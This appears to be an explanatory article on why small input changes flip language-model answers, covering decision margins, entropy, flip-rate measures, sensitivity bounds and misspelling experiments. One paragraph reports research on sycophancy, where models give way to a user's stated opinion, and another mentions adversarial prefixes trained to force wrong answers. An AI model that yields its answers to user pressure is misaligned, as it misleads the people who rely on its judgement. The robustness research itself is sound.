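# Near-tied answers and decision margins as an explanation of answer flips in language models

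## What is an answer flip, and what is a decision margin?

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, and it answers a question by continuing a prompt that contains the question. An *answer flip* is a change in the model's chosen answer after a change to the input that should not affect the answer. The input change, such as a paraphrase, a typing error, or a new order of the options, is a *perturbation*. According to one explanation, flips happen mainly when the model is uncertain, with two answers almost equally probable before the perturbation.

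*perturber* (Tran, 2026), which describes a software library of such edits, gives a typical case from ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions. Asked "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?", the model correctly ranked "Wind" highest. After an edit changed "of the following" to "off the following", the same model ranked "Snow" highest. The answer options did not change, and a second language model judged the two wordings equivalent. Tran selected the case because it flipped, so it does not show how often flips happen.

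### From scores to an answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After processing a prompt, the model has a raw score, or *logit*, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. For candidate answers with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of answer $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

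The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities sum to one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Researchers commonly get "the model's answer" from these scores in one of four ways, and the choice affects which items count as flips and whether a margin is available.

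The way to measure a decision margin that takes the least computation is to compare first-token logits. The prompt ends where the answer should start, and the researcher compares the scores the model gives each option label as the next token. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, did this with 34 models and took the most probable token as the answer. But a reply need not start with its answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes replies that open with "I believe", and replies such as "A possible answer could be C", where the opening "A" is only an article. The discrepancy was large in some older chat models. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first-token choice of Llama2-7b-Chat differed from its written answer on 51.4% of questions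 from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, so a first-token margin from a model like this describes a choice that the written answer contradicts about half the time. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Gemma-7b-Inst scored 30.2% on MMLU by first token and 50.8% by written answer, although the two scores for Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 were within half a point of each other.

A researcher can also score each candidate as a whole string by appending it to the prompt and reading off the probability of each of its tokens given the ones before. This method, usually called teacher forcing, doesn't require the model to generate anything. The string's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Longer strings get lower totals, so many researchers divide by length. Tran's precipitation example comes from this kind of scoring. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), Yu, Xie and colleagues tested six models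 on French questions with missing accents, missing apostrophes and typing errors. They scored short codes such as "A)" by average log-probability per token, then applied softmax across the candidates. When the strings are full answer texts, their phrasing also affects the score. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) argues that an unusual phrasing can lower the score of an answer the model knows, and scores each option by its best paraphrase.

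Parsing free text is closer to what a user sees. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, had two models reply in a fixed format containing one letter, and used a parser that did not mistake the "A" in "Answer: C" for a choice. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, a benchmark of chest X-ray questions for models that take both images and text, searched the replies for words such as "present" and "absent". They dropped between 3.2% and 8.7% of responses, depending on the model, because the parser could not classify them as yes or no. Hedges like "possibly" were among the most common reasons. A model might be expected to hedge when the two answers are close, so dropping hedged replies may remove some of the near-tied items that the explanation concerns. Parsed text also gives an answer without a margin.

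Finally, a researcher can ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. Most deployed models draw each token at random according to its probability. A *temperature* setting controls how random the draw is, and at zero the model should always produce the top token. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked each question ten times and called the model sure when at least nine answers agreed. Llama-3-8B met that standard on 53% of questions at temperature 0.3 and on 11% at temperature 1.0, while the much larger Llama-3.3-70B stayed between 94% and 98%. At temperature 0.3, the instruction-tuned version of the 8B model was sure but wrong on 22% of all questions. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) defines a flip as a change in the most common answer, which is the natural definition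 for repeated samples. The counts also give a rough margin, but they carry sampling noise.

### Margin, confidence and entropy

Sort the candidates so that $p_{(1)}$ is the highest probability and $p_{(2)}$ the next highest, with logits $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$. The *decision margin* is the gap between these two answers, and it comes in two units:

$$m_p = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}, \qquad m_z = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)} = \ln\frac{p_{(1)}}{p_{(2)}}.$$

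A *near-tie* is an item on which the margin is close to zero. *Confidence* is simply $p_{(1)}$, the probability of the chosen answer. (Whether answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time is a separate matter, calibration.) *Predictive entropy* measures how spread out the whole distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i.$$

It is zero when one answer has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ answers are equally likely.

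For example, a model might assign logits of 2.0, 1.8, 0.5 and 0 to options A, B, C and D of a question. A perturbation then raises the logit of B by 0.3 and leaves the others unchanged.

| Option | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 46% | 2.0 | 41% |
| B | 1.8 | 38% | 2.1 | 45% |
| C | 0.5 | 10% | 0.5 | 9% |
| D | 0 | 6% | 0 | 5% |

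Before the edit, the model picks A with a confidence of 46% and a margin of 8 percentage points, or 0.2 logits. The entropy is 1.13, against a maximum of 1.39 for four options. After the edit, B leads, and the logit margin, measured as A's lead over B, has gone from +0.2 to −0.1, a *margin shift* of −0.3. If A had started with a logit of 4.0, the same edit would have lowered its probability from 86% to 83% without changing the answer.

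These quantities usually move together, but not always. Suppose that on another question the model again gives its top answer 46%, with the remaining 54% split evenly among three rivals at 18% each. Confidence is the same as before, but the margin is now 28 points, more than three times as wide, and entropy has risen to 1.28. This question looks more uncertain than the first when measured by entropy, yet considerably safer when measured by margin. A study that predicts flips from entropy is therefore testing something slightly different from one that uses the margin, at least when there are more than two options.

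For yes/no questions, researchers often use a signed margin. Sadanandan and Behzadan subtract the "no" logit from the "yes" logit, so a positive margin means yes and a flip is a change of sign. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, likewise places the decision boundary at a margin of zero.

A perturbation can also change a model's probabilities substantially without causing a flip, and a count of flips would miss that change. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a kinetic energy problem that also mentioned the laboratory's floor area, which is irrelevant. The model correctly answered 36.0 J whether the area was 10 or 80 square metres, but the log-probability of that answer fell by 1.03 between the two versions, so its probability fell by a factor of about 2.8.

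### Counting flips

Published flip rates are hard to compare because researchers count different things. In the invented results below, one model answered five questions, each in its original wording and three paraphrases.

| Question | Correct answer | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | B | B | B |
| 3 | C | C | D | D | C |
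| 4 | D | A | D | A | A |
| 5 | B | C | C | A | C |

One measure counts a question as flipped if any paraphrase gets a different answer from the original. Questions 3, 4 and 5 qualify, so the rate is 60%. Another measure is the share of pairs of wordings of the same question that get different answers. Each question has six pairs, and 10 of the 30 pairs get different answers, so the rate is 33%. A third measure, for researchers who care only about harmful flips, counts questions with a flip from correct to incorrect. Only question 3 qualifies, so the rate is 20%, or one in three if the denominator is the questions the model first got right.

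Sadanandan and Behzadan define a flip by the any-paraphrase rule. On a subset of 500 questions, they found a correlation of 0.94 between the flip rate under this rule and the share of disagreeing pairs, and both measures ranked the models in the same order. The two measures may therefore rank models alike, but their values differ, and the any-paraphrase rate rises with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, the rate would be 5% with one paraphrase and 23% with five.

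Accuracy is a poor substitute for any of these. Under paraphrase 1 in the table, two answers change but accuracy stays at 60%, because one answer becomes incorrect and the other becomes correct. The same happens in real data. When Yu and colleagues applied the heavier of their two levels of French misspelling to the model Gemma-3-4B-it, 11.5% of its answers changed, but accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. Of all answers, 5.3% went from correct to incorrect and 4.0% from incorrect to correct, and the rest of the changes were from one wrong answer to another. Tran reports that swapping easily confused words, as in the precipitation question, changed around fifty answers on each model tested but had almost no net effect on accuracy.

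A study that counts only correct-to-incorrect flips leaves out every question the model first got wrong, so it cannot show whether wrong answers with wide decision margins are stable.

### Measuring the link

Studies of this link often use two statistics. The first, *AUROC*, applies when each item either flipped or did not. It is the chance that a score, such as entropy or the narrowness of the margin, ranks a randomly chosen flipped item above a randomly chosen stable one. Three flipped and two stable questions make six such pairs, and a score that orders five of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Mishra and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well two methods predicted which physics problems would show a large drop in confidence when an irrelevant detail changed. A classifier built on the model's entropy scored 0.727, while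 another language model acting as judge scored 0.480, slightly worse than guessing.

*Rank correlation* (usually Spearman's) suits items that have a flip rate rather than a yes-or-no outcome. It ranks the items by margin and by flip rate, then measures how well the two rankings agree, from 1 for identical to −1 for exactly reversed. If narrow margins go with frequent flips, the correlation should be clearly negative. Both statistics use only the order of the items, so neither gives the number of flips.

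### Two claims

The explanation is easiest to test as two separate claims. The *concentration claim* is that most flips happen on near-ties. The *stability claim* is that answers with wide margins rarely flip. The claims differ because the first is measured over all flips and the second over all wide-margin answers.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, half are near-ties and half have wide margins. A perturbation flips 300 of the near-ties and 100 of the others. Three quarters of the flips fall on near-ties, which supports the claim that flips are concentrated there. But one in five wide-margin answers also flipped, too many to call those answers stable. Predicting flips from the near-tie label alone would give an AUROC of about 0.71 (counting tied pairs as half), which is respectable but does not show that wide-margin answers are unstable.

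Wide-margin answers can also account for most flips even when they rarely flip. For example, a model with only 20 near-ties in 1,000 questions might flip on 10 of them and on 20 of the remaining 980. Wide-margin answers then flip about 2% of the time, which supports the stability claim, but two thirds of the flips fall outside the near-ties. This pattern is more likely the more confident a model is across a benchmark.

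The same arithmetic appears in research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to give way to a user's opinion. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect on flips about 40 percentage points larger near the model's decision boundary than on items the model was certain of. Yet those certain items accounted for about half of the total effect in the most affected models. These are not answer flips in the strict sense, because an opposing opinion is not a harmless rewording, but many answers that had looked secure flipped even though flipping was strongly related to margin.

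Both claims also depend on where the researcher draws the line between narrow and wide margins. Yu and colleagues sort each model's correct answers by probability margin and split them into four equal groups, so even a very confident model has a "lowest-margin" group. That group can include answers with wide margins, and flips among them would still count as evidence that flips concentrate at narrow margins.

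## Why should small changes flip mainly the near-tied answers?

A perturbation changes an answer only if it moves the decision margin past zero. If harmless edits usually move margins by small amounts, the answers they flip will mostly be near-ties. The explanation therefore depends on the size of the shifts as much as on the margins.

### A margin and a random shift

Suppose a language model prefers its best answer to the runner-up by $m$ logits. A rewording adds a margin shift $s$, which is negative when the rewording favours the runner-up, and the answer flips if $m + s < 0$. Over many rewordings, the shifts have an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how widely they vary. If they follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), then

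$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m+\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

The table below applies this formula to questions with two options, assuming that rewordings favour neither option on average ($\mu = 0$). The values are illustrative and do not come from fitting the formula to a real model.

| Logit margin | Confidence | Flips under one rewording, $\sigma = 1$ | Flips at least once in five, $\sigma = 1$ | Flips under one rewording, $\sigma = 4$ |
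|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 42% | 93% | 48% |
| 1 | 73% | 16% | 58% | 40% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 23% |

When $\sigma$ is 1, the 55% answer flips about 300 times as often as the 95% answer. When $\sigma$ is 4, it flips only about twice as often, and the 95% answer is no longer safe. (The column for five rewordings assumes that they are independent. Real rewordings of one question have much in common, so the true figures would usually be lower.)

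Stability in this model depends on the margin divided by the sensitivity $\sigma$, the typical size of a shift. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026), a study of models that can generate tokens in any order, calls this ratio a "standardized margin" and uses it to calculate how often a token beats its strongest rival when the logits are noisy. Confidence alone doesn't determine the ratio, because doubling every logit in a model would double both the margins and the shifts. An answer with a margin of 1 logit would rise from 73% to 88% confidence but still flip 16% of the time.

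The share of flips that fall on near-ties also depends on how many questions have narrow margins. On a hypothetical benchmark with margins spread evenly from 0 to 10 logits, about 4% of answers flip when $\sigma = 1$, and 79% of those flips fall on the tenth of questions with margins below 1 logit. When $\sigma = 4$, about 16% of answers flip, but only 28% of those flips fall on that tenth, and about a third fall on questions with margins above 3 logits. So the concentration and stability claims both hold with $\sigma = 1$ but not with $\sigma = 4$, although the margins are identical.

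When shifts are small and favour neither answer, there is a convenient approximation:

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \rho(0) \times \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|s|,$$

where $\rho(0)$ is the density of questions at a margin of zero and $\mathbb{E}|s|$ is the average size of a shift. The half is there because half of the shifts widen the margin. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives this result for models that have been shrunk to save memory, but the argument does not depend on the source of the shifts. For the imaginary benchmark with $\sigma = 1$, the density is 0.1 per logit and the average shift is 0.8 logits, which gives the 4% above. Under this approximation, only the questions near zero matter. Two models with the same average margin can have very different flip rates if one of them has more near-ties.

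### The same shift moves probability most near 50%

With two options, the probability of the first is $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is its logit minus the second option's. The slope of this curve is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and shrinks as the probability approaches 0% or 100%. A shift of 0.1 logits moves the probability by about 2.5 percentage points at 50%, by 0.5 points at 95%, and by 0.1 points at 99%.

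It would be easy to conclude that confident answers are stable because their probabilities hardly move. But the softmax function never changes the order of the answers, so the flip happens at a logit margin of zero regardless of how flat the probability curve is elsewhere. What protects a confident answer is its distance from zero in logits. The flatness of the curve can in fact hide a loss of that protection. An answer that loses 1 logit of a 3-logit margin falls from 95% to 88%, which looks minor, although the answer is a third of the way to a flip. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), which examines language models that stand in for people in choice experiments, reports log-odds partly for this reason. (The log-odds of one of two options are the same as its logit margin.)

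The slope matters more directly when the model samples its answer. A small shift then changes how often each answer appears, and the change is largest for answers with a probability near 50%.

### Which shifts count?

A perturbation can change every logit substantially and still leave the margin where it was. Suppose that it moves each of the top two logits with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and that the two movements have a correlation of $r$. The margin is the difference between the logits, so

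$$\sigma = \tau\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

If the two logits move independently, the margin shift is about 1.4 times as variable as the shift in either logit. If their movements have a correlation of 0.9, the margin shift is less than half as variable as the shift in either logit, because most of the movement is common to both answers and cancels out.

Some evidence suggests that the scores of correct and wrong options can move together by large amounts. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, scoring each option by its best paraphrase instead of its original wording raised the average log-probability of correct options by 1.50 and of wrong options by 1.79 on an English test with a one-billion-parameter model. On a Spanish test, the increases were 1.83 for correct options and 1.71 for wrong ones. The gap between the two average increases was typically below 0.3 across the six settings tested,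 so paraphrasing changed the correct answer's lead only slightly on average. Even with these small gaps, accuracy fell by 1.9 points on the English test and rose by 4.0 on the Spanish one.

Individual shifts can be large even when the average shift is small, because movements in opposite directions cancel. In the French misspelling experiments by Yu and colleagues, average confidence fell by less than 1.5 percentage points for every model at both levels of misspelling, yet between 3.2% and 11.5% of answers changed. In the formula, $\mu$ can be close to zero while $\sigma$ is large enough to cause many flips. The average shift is not always negligible, however, since a new option order can push many answers toward the same position.

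*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (Chen, 2026) tested a much stronger push. Chen trained prefixes, short sequences of input vectors that don't correspond to readable text, to turn correct answers on logic problems into a chosen wrong answer. When placed before reworded problems, the prefixes flipped 40% to 90% of the targeted answers, depending on the model and condition. They mainly made the models favor one answer across problems, which resembles a large $\mu$.

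Chen then tried to predict the new margins from each problem's original margin and its correct answer. For the two Qwen models, these predictions often identified which answers would flip but generally got the size of the new margin wrong. The predicted sizes were closer for Gemma 4 31B. A simple shift model can therefore predict flips correctly even when it gets the shifts wrong, because a flip depends only on the sign of the final margin. These prefixes were optimised to cause errors, so their flip rates don't show how ordinary rewording would affect answers.

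The assumption that shifts are normally distributed may also fail. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answered "Is there pleural effusion?" with a margin of 8.75 in favour of yes. Asked "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same image, it had a margin of 0.625 in favour of no. With $\sigma = 1$, a normal distribution would practically never produce a shift of 9.375. Either the typical shift for this model is much larger, or extreme shifts are more common than a normal distribution allows. The example comes from a collection of flips, so it can't show how common such cases are.

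### Bounding the change in log-probability

The simple model treats sensitivity as a given number. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to derive it from the model's internal computation. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Two prompts with the same meaning produce two hidden states, $h_0$ and $h_1$. If these are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with its tangent, gives the change in the log-probability of a token $y$:

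$$\Delta \log \pi(y) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top}(h_1 - h_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla_h \log \pi$ gives the direction in which the log-probability rises fastest and how steeply it rises. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors cannot be larger than the product of their lengths, so, to first order,

$$|\Delta \log \pi(y)| \leq \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|.$$

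The change is at most the steepness multiplied by the distance between the hidden states. It reaches that limit only if the rewording moves the hidden state exactly along the gradient, so the actual change may be much smaller.

This bound concerns one token's probability, which can fall without causing a flip. Applying the same reasoning to the logit margin gives a condition for stability. To first order, the answer cannot flip if

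$$\|h_1 - h_0\| < \frac{m}{\|\nabla_h m\|}.$$

The right-hand side is again a margin divided by a sensitivity, with the steepness of the margin now in the place of $\sigma$.

Liu and Chu tested their bound on 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from nearly zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not by enough to offset this growth, so the bound rose. They contrast this with an image classifier, in which the representations of same-class images moved closer together through most layers. A Taylor expansion is reliable only for small movements, so the approximation becomes harder to trust as the distance grows. Liu and Chu acknowledge that it may introduce errors.

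In most comparisons, typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by replacing one to three words with equivalents. This suggests that $\sigma$ depends on the kind of edit as well as the model, although a larger movement is not necessarily toward a different answer.

To test whether the distance has a causal effect, Liu and Chu replaced one prompt's hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from an equivalent prompt. Without this intervention, the correct answer's log-probability in Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge changed by an average of 2.49, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the model reduced the average change to 1.66, halfway to 1.06, and three quarters of the way to 0.73. Some reduction is expected, since the intervention makes the two runs more alike from that layer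 on.

Liu and Chu also compared the bound with an existing measure, PromptSensiScore, which is the share of template pairs for which a model answers a given question correctly with one template and incorrectly with the other. Within each family of models, those with a higher average bound had a higher score. They call the correlation strong but report no coefficient, and they fitted each line to at most three models. The line for the Llama family uses only two, and a line always fits two points exactly. The comparison is also between models, so it does not show that the bound can identify the questions on which a given model will flip.

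Their last finding is that the template explained more of the variation in logits than the question did, in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. This doesn't show that formatting matters more than content, because the analysis used the logit of a single token instead of the margin between two. Some of the templates end with "Answer:", which makes a letter a likely next token, and others end straight after the last option. A difference like this could raise or lower the logits of A, B, C and D together and have little effect on which is highest.

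### The Token Constraint Bound

*Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the *Token Constraint Bound*, a measure of how far the final hidden state $h$, which the model turns into probabilities, could move before those probabilities changed by more than a set amount. Unlike Liu and Chu's bound, it requires only one prompt, so it measures sensitivity to a possible movement of $h$ rather than the effect of an actual rewording.

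Every token $i$ in the vocabulary has a fixed vector $w_i$, called its output embedding. The token's logit is the dot product of $w_i$ and $h$, and its probability is $p_i$. The bound is

$$\delta_{\text{TCB}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2\,\|w_i - \bar{w}\|^2}}, \qquad \bar{w} = \sum_i p_i w_i.$$

The bound is the largest movement of $h$ that, to first order, keeps the change in the whole list of probabilities within the tolerance $\epsilon$. It equals $\epsilon$ divided by a measure of how strongly the probabilities respond to a movement of $h$. To get this measure, one takes each embedding's squared distance from the probability-weighted average embedding, multiplies it by the square of that embedding's probability, adds up the results, and takes the square root. A larger bound means the probabilities are more stable.

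The argument that probabilities can hide fragility comes from the embeddings. Probabilities depend on the current logits, but the rate at which the logits change depends on the positions of the embeddings. The top two tokens show this most simply. The shortest movement of $h$ that makes them tie has length

$$\frac{m}{\|w_1 - w_2\|},$$

where $m$ is the logit margin. Suppose that one answer has a 3-logit margin and its embedding is 1 unit from its rival's, while another has a 1-logit margin and the two embeddings are 0.25 units apart. The first needs a movement of 3 units and the second a movement of 4. If each question has only two options, the 73% answer is then harder to flip than the 95% answer. (This is a worst-case distance, as in research on adversarial examples, and an ordinary rewording may move $h$ in a harmless direction.)

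The Token Constraint Bound limits the change in the whole list of probabilities, so it does not measure the distance to the next flip of the top answer. Liu and colleagues set the tolerance, $\epsilon$, to 1 in all their experiments. Moving 71 percentage points from one token to another is a change of about that size, so a 97% answer could fall to 26% within the tolerance. They use the bound only to compare cases, which is reasonable.

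The difference matters in their results, which come mainly from Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how the bound varied with the logit margin and with the *effective vocabulary size*, which is roughly the number of tokens that share the probability. On 309 varied prompts, the bound correlated at 0.95 with effective vocabulary size and −0.40 with the margin. On 360 prompts chosen for high confidence, it correlated at only 0.08 with effective vocabulary size and 0.62 with the margin.

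Among confident answers, the bound behaves as the near-tie explanation would suggest, with wider margins going with greater stability. Across varied prompts, this relationship reverses. When many tokens share the probability, each has only a little, and a movement of $h$ changes each token's probability only a little. The slightest movement could change which token comes first whether two tokens are exactly tied or 100 are, but the bound would be about seven times as high for 100, given embeddings equally far from their average.

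To test whether the embeddings matter independently of the probabilities, Liu and colleagues altered the embeddings of the ten strongest rivals while holding the hidden state and the probabilities fixed. They predicted that moving the rivals toward the top token would raise the bound and moving them away would lower it. Both predictions held for 90% of prompts. This confirms that the formula responds to geometry, but it does not show that real answers with a low bound flip more often. Their example of a confident but fragile answer, the word "Cement" at 95% probability with a bound of only 1.8, is a conceptual illustration, not a measurement.

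The evidence closest to actual flips comes from research on prompt selection. Liu and colleagues compared a baseline prompt with two improved ones and measured the lowest accuracy under perturbations such as paraphrases and reordered examples.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Average bound | Lowest accuracy under perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55% | 15.4 | 25% |
| Chosen to make the target answer more probable | 70% | 18.2 | 40% |
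| Chosen for accuracy and a higher bound | 72% | 35.8 | 65% |

The two improved prompts had nearly the same ordinary accuracy, but the one chosen with the bound held up much better under perturbation. This supports using the bound to choose between prompts. It is weaker support for using it to choose between questions, because the experiment did not test whether questions with a low bound were the ones that flipped. Another table in the paper, labeled as illustrative, suggests that a low bound does not identify them. On MMLU with the baseline prompt, the average bound was 772 for questions the model answered reliably and 1,983 for ambiguous ones. The lowest accuracy under perturbation was 80% for the reliable questions and 15% for the ambiguous ones.

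A wrong answer can also have a high bound. In one arithmetic problem, a man earns $0.25 per branch trimmed, and the model has to find the average number of branches per tree. With the baseline prompt, accuracy was 100%, the margin was 3.25 logits, and the bound was 8.2. Adding the irrelevant remark that he works seven days a week reduced accuracy to 0%, while the margin rose to 5.23 and the bound to 47. With a different instruction and no worked examples, accuracy was still 0%, the margin was 11.29, and the bound was about 49,000. Liu and colleagues describe such answers as confidently and stably wrong. But they took these measurements just before the first token of the final answer, after the model had written out its reasoning. That reasoning may have almost entirely determined the answer, so a wide margin at that point does not show that the model would reason the same way if the question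 were reworded.

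## Do flips under rewording and typing errors fall on low-margin items?

A direct test of the near-tie explanation requires a measure of uncertainty for each question and a record of which answers flipped. Three of the studies below have both, and all three found that flips were more common on uncertain questions. In a French benchmark, the quarter of correct answers with the narrowest margins accounted for most of the flips to a wrong answer in every model. A fourth study had no access to the models' probabilities, so its evidence is indirect and weaker.

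### Confidence and prompt templates

PromptSensiScore, the measure that Liu and Chu compared with their bound, comes from Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*. They put each question to a model in 12 prompt templates, three in each of four styles: a plain question, a role for the model to play, emotional encouragement, and instructions about the output. The score is the share of the 66 template pairs that disagree on correctness, so for a question with $k$ wrong answers out of 12 it is

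$$S = \frac{k(12-k)}{66}.$$

One wrong answer out of twelve gives a score of 0.17, three give 0.41, and six give the maximum of 0.55. Twelve wrong answers give zero, even if the model chose several different wrong options, because the score only measures changes in correctness.

To compare this score with confidence, Zhuo and colleagues tested three models (Mistral-7B-Instruct and two sizes of InternLM2) on CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of five-option questions about everyday knowledge. For each question, they averaged the probability of the model's top answer token over the 12 templates. In each model, average confidence was highest on the least sensitive questions and lower on the more sensitive ones.

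This comparison is between questions within one model, which is what testing the near-tie explanation requires. Comparisons between models can be misleading. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, GPT-4o was about twice as sensitive as Llama3-70B-Instruct (0.15 against 0.07), even though its average accuracy was higher (80% against 71%). Zhuo and colleagues found that both models solved the easier problems with every template. On the harder ones, GPT-4o often succeeded with some templates and failed with others, while Llama tended to fail with all of them, which partly explains its low sensitivity.

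Zhuo and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is essentially a reflection of the model's confidence. This goes further than their result, because the average confidence in a group of questions doesn't show how often confident answers flip. They also computed confidence from the same 12 templates that produced the flips, so they did not predict the flips in advance.

### Where the flips fell under French misspellings

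Yu and colleagues measured the margin before the perturbation. Their benchmark has 4,200 French questions, 600 from each of seven tasks: rating product reviews, judging whether one statement follows from another, reading comprehension, choosing how a passage continues, mathematics, choosing the more moral of two actions, and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The models chose an option without writing out any reasoning.

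Every question has a light and a heavy misspelling. The light version changes about 5% of the words and the heavy version about 10%, or half those shares when the edit is a missing apostrophe. The heavy version keeps all the light edits and adds at least one more. A typing error swaps one letter for its neighbour on a French keyboard, unless the result would be another common word. Two language models screened the questions for changes of meaning, and three annotators checked a random sample of 210. The annotators agreed unanimously on 98% of their initial ratings, and the whole review led to only four replacements.

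The answer to one mathematics question is 300 (30,000 divided by 10 twice). Qwen3-14B still chose it after light accent removal but switched to a wrong option after heavy removal.

The main test uses the four margin groups described earlier, which Yu and colleagues formed from each model's correct answers to 3,360 of the questions. If flips were unrelated to the margin, about 25% of them would fall in each group. The table shows how many correct answers became incorrect and what share of these came from the lowest-margin group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

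| Model | Flips, light edits | Share in lowest quarter | Flips, heavy edits | Share in lowest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71 | 92% (84–97) | 115 | 86% (79–92) |
| Qwen3-14B | 53 | 96% (90–100) | 90 | 83% (76–91) |
| Qwen3-32B | 52 | 92% (84–98) | 79 | 94% (88–99) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 118 | 73% (65–81) | 178 | 63% (56–70) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 64 | 97% (92–100) | 116 | 85% (79–91) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67 | 94% (88–99) | 90 | 87% (79–93) |

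These shares strongly support the concentration claim. Combining the counts with each model's accuracy also gives flip rates, which can be used to check the stability claim. Under heavy edits, between 11% and 16% of answers in the lowest-margin quarter flipped in five of the models, compared with fewer than 1% in the other three quarters. For Gemma-3-4B, the rates were about 22% and 4%. So in most of these models, correct answers rarely flipped unless their margins were narrow, and even most answers with narrow margins did not flip.

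The lowest-margin quarter's share of flips fell with heavier edits in five of the six models. The shift model predicts this, because larger shifts can overturn wider margins. The evidence is modest, since the intervals for light and heavy edits overlap in most models and the share rose slightly for Qwen3-32B.

Gemma-3-4B's flips are the least concentrated in the lowest-margin quarter, with a noticeable number in the second. It is also the smallest and least accurate of the six models, and it flips most often. It may have so many near-ties that they extend beyond the lowest quarter, or misspellings may shift its margins more relative to their size. The quarters cannot distinguish these possibilities because they rank the margins without giving their size.

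The result is also limited to flips from correct to incorrect, which make up about half of all flips in each model, so it does not cover cases where the first answer was wrong.

The quarters also pool seven tasks that differ widely in difficulty. Qwen3-8B got about 91% of the reading questions right but 56% of the review ratings. If harder tasks have narrower margins, the lowest quarter contains more questions from those tasks, and some of the concentration of flips there may reflect differences between tasks. Sorting the questions by margin within each task would show how much.

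### How far the margins moved

In a second test, Yu and colleagues measured how far the margins fell. The margin here is the correct answer's log-probability score minus that of its strongest rival, and the benchmark uses these scores as logits. The average falls under heavy edits were as follows.

| Model | Average fall, all questions | Average fall, correct answers that became incorrect |
|---|---|---|
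| Qwen3-8B | 0.11 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.15 | 1.46 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.11 | 3.54 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.22 | 3.81 |

Light edits produced the same pattern. Margins fell by an average of 0.06 to 0.16 on all questions and 0.77 to 3.14 on the flipped ones. The flipped questions mostly had narrow margins, but their margins also fell about 9 to 50 times as far as the average.

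Much of the difference between the flipped questions and the full set, and possibly all of it, comes from how the two groups were formed, so it does not show that the flipped questions were unusually sensitive to misspelling. A correct answer becomes incorrect only if its margin falls by more than its starting value, so a group of flipped questions will always contain large falls. The average for all questions is small partly because rises cancel falls.

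The shift model shows how large this selection effect can be. Suppose that every question is equally sensitive, that shifts are normally distributed with an average of zero, and that margins are spread evenly near zero. A fall of 2 units then flips twice as many questions as a fall of 1 unit, because it overturns every margin between 0 and 2. Large falls are therefore overrepresented among the flips, and the average fall in the flipped group is

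$$\mathbb{E}[\text{fall} \mid \text{flip}] = \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{2}\,\sigma \approx 1.25\,\sigma,$$

even though the average change over all questions is zero. Under these assumptions, the falls in the flipped groups correspond to a $\sigma$ of about 0.6 to 1.2 for the Qwen models and 2.2 to 3.0 for the Gemma models. No question needs to be especially sensitive to produce the gap in the table.

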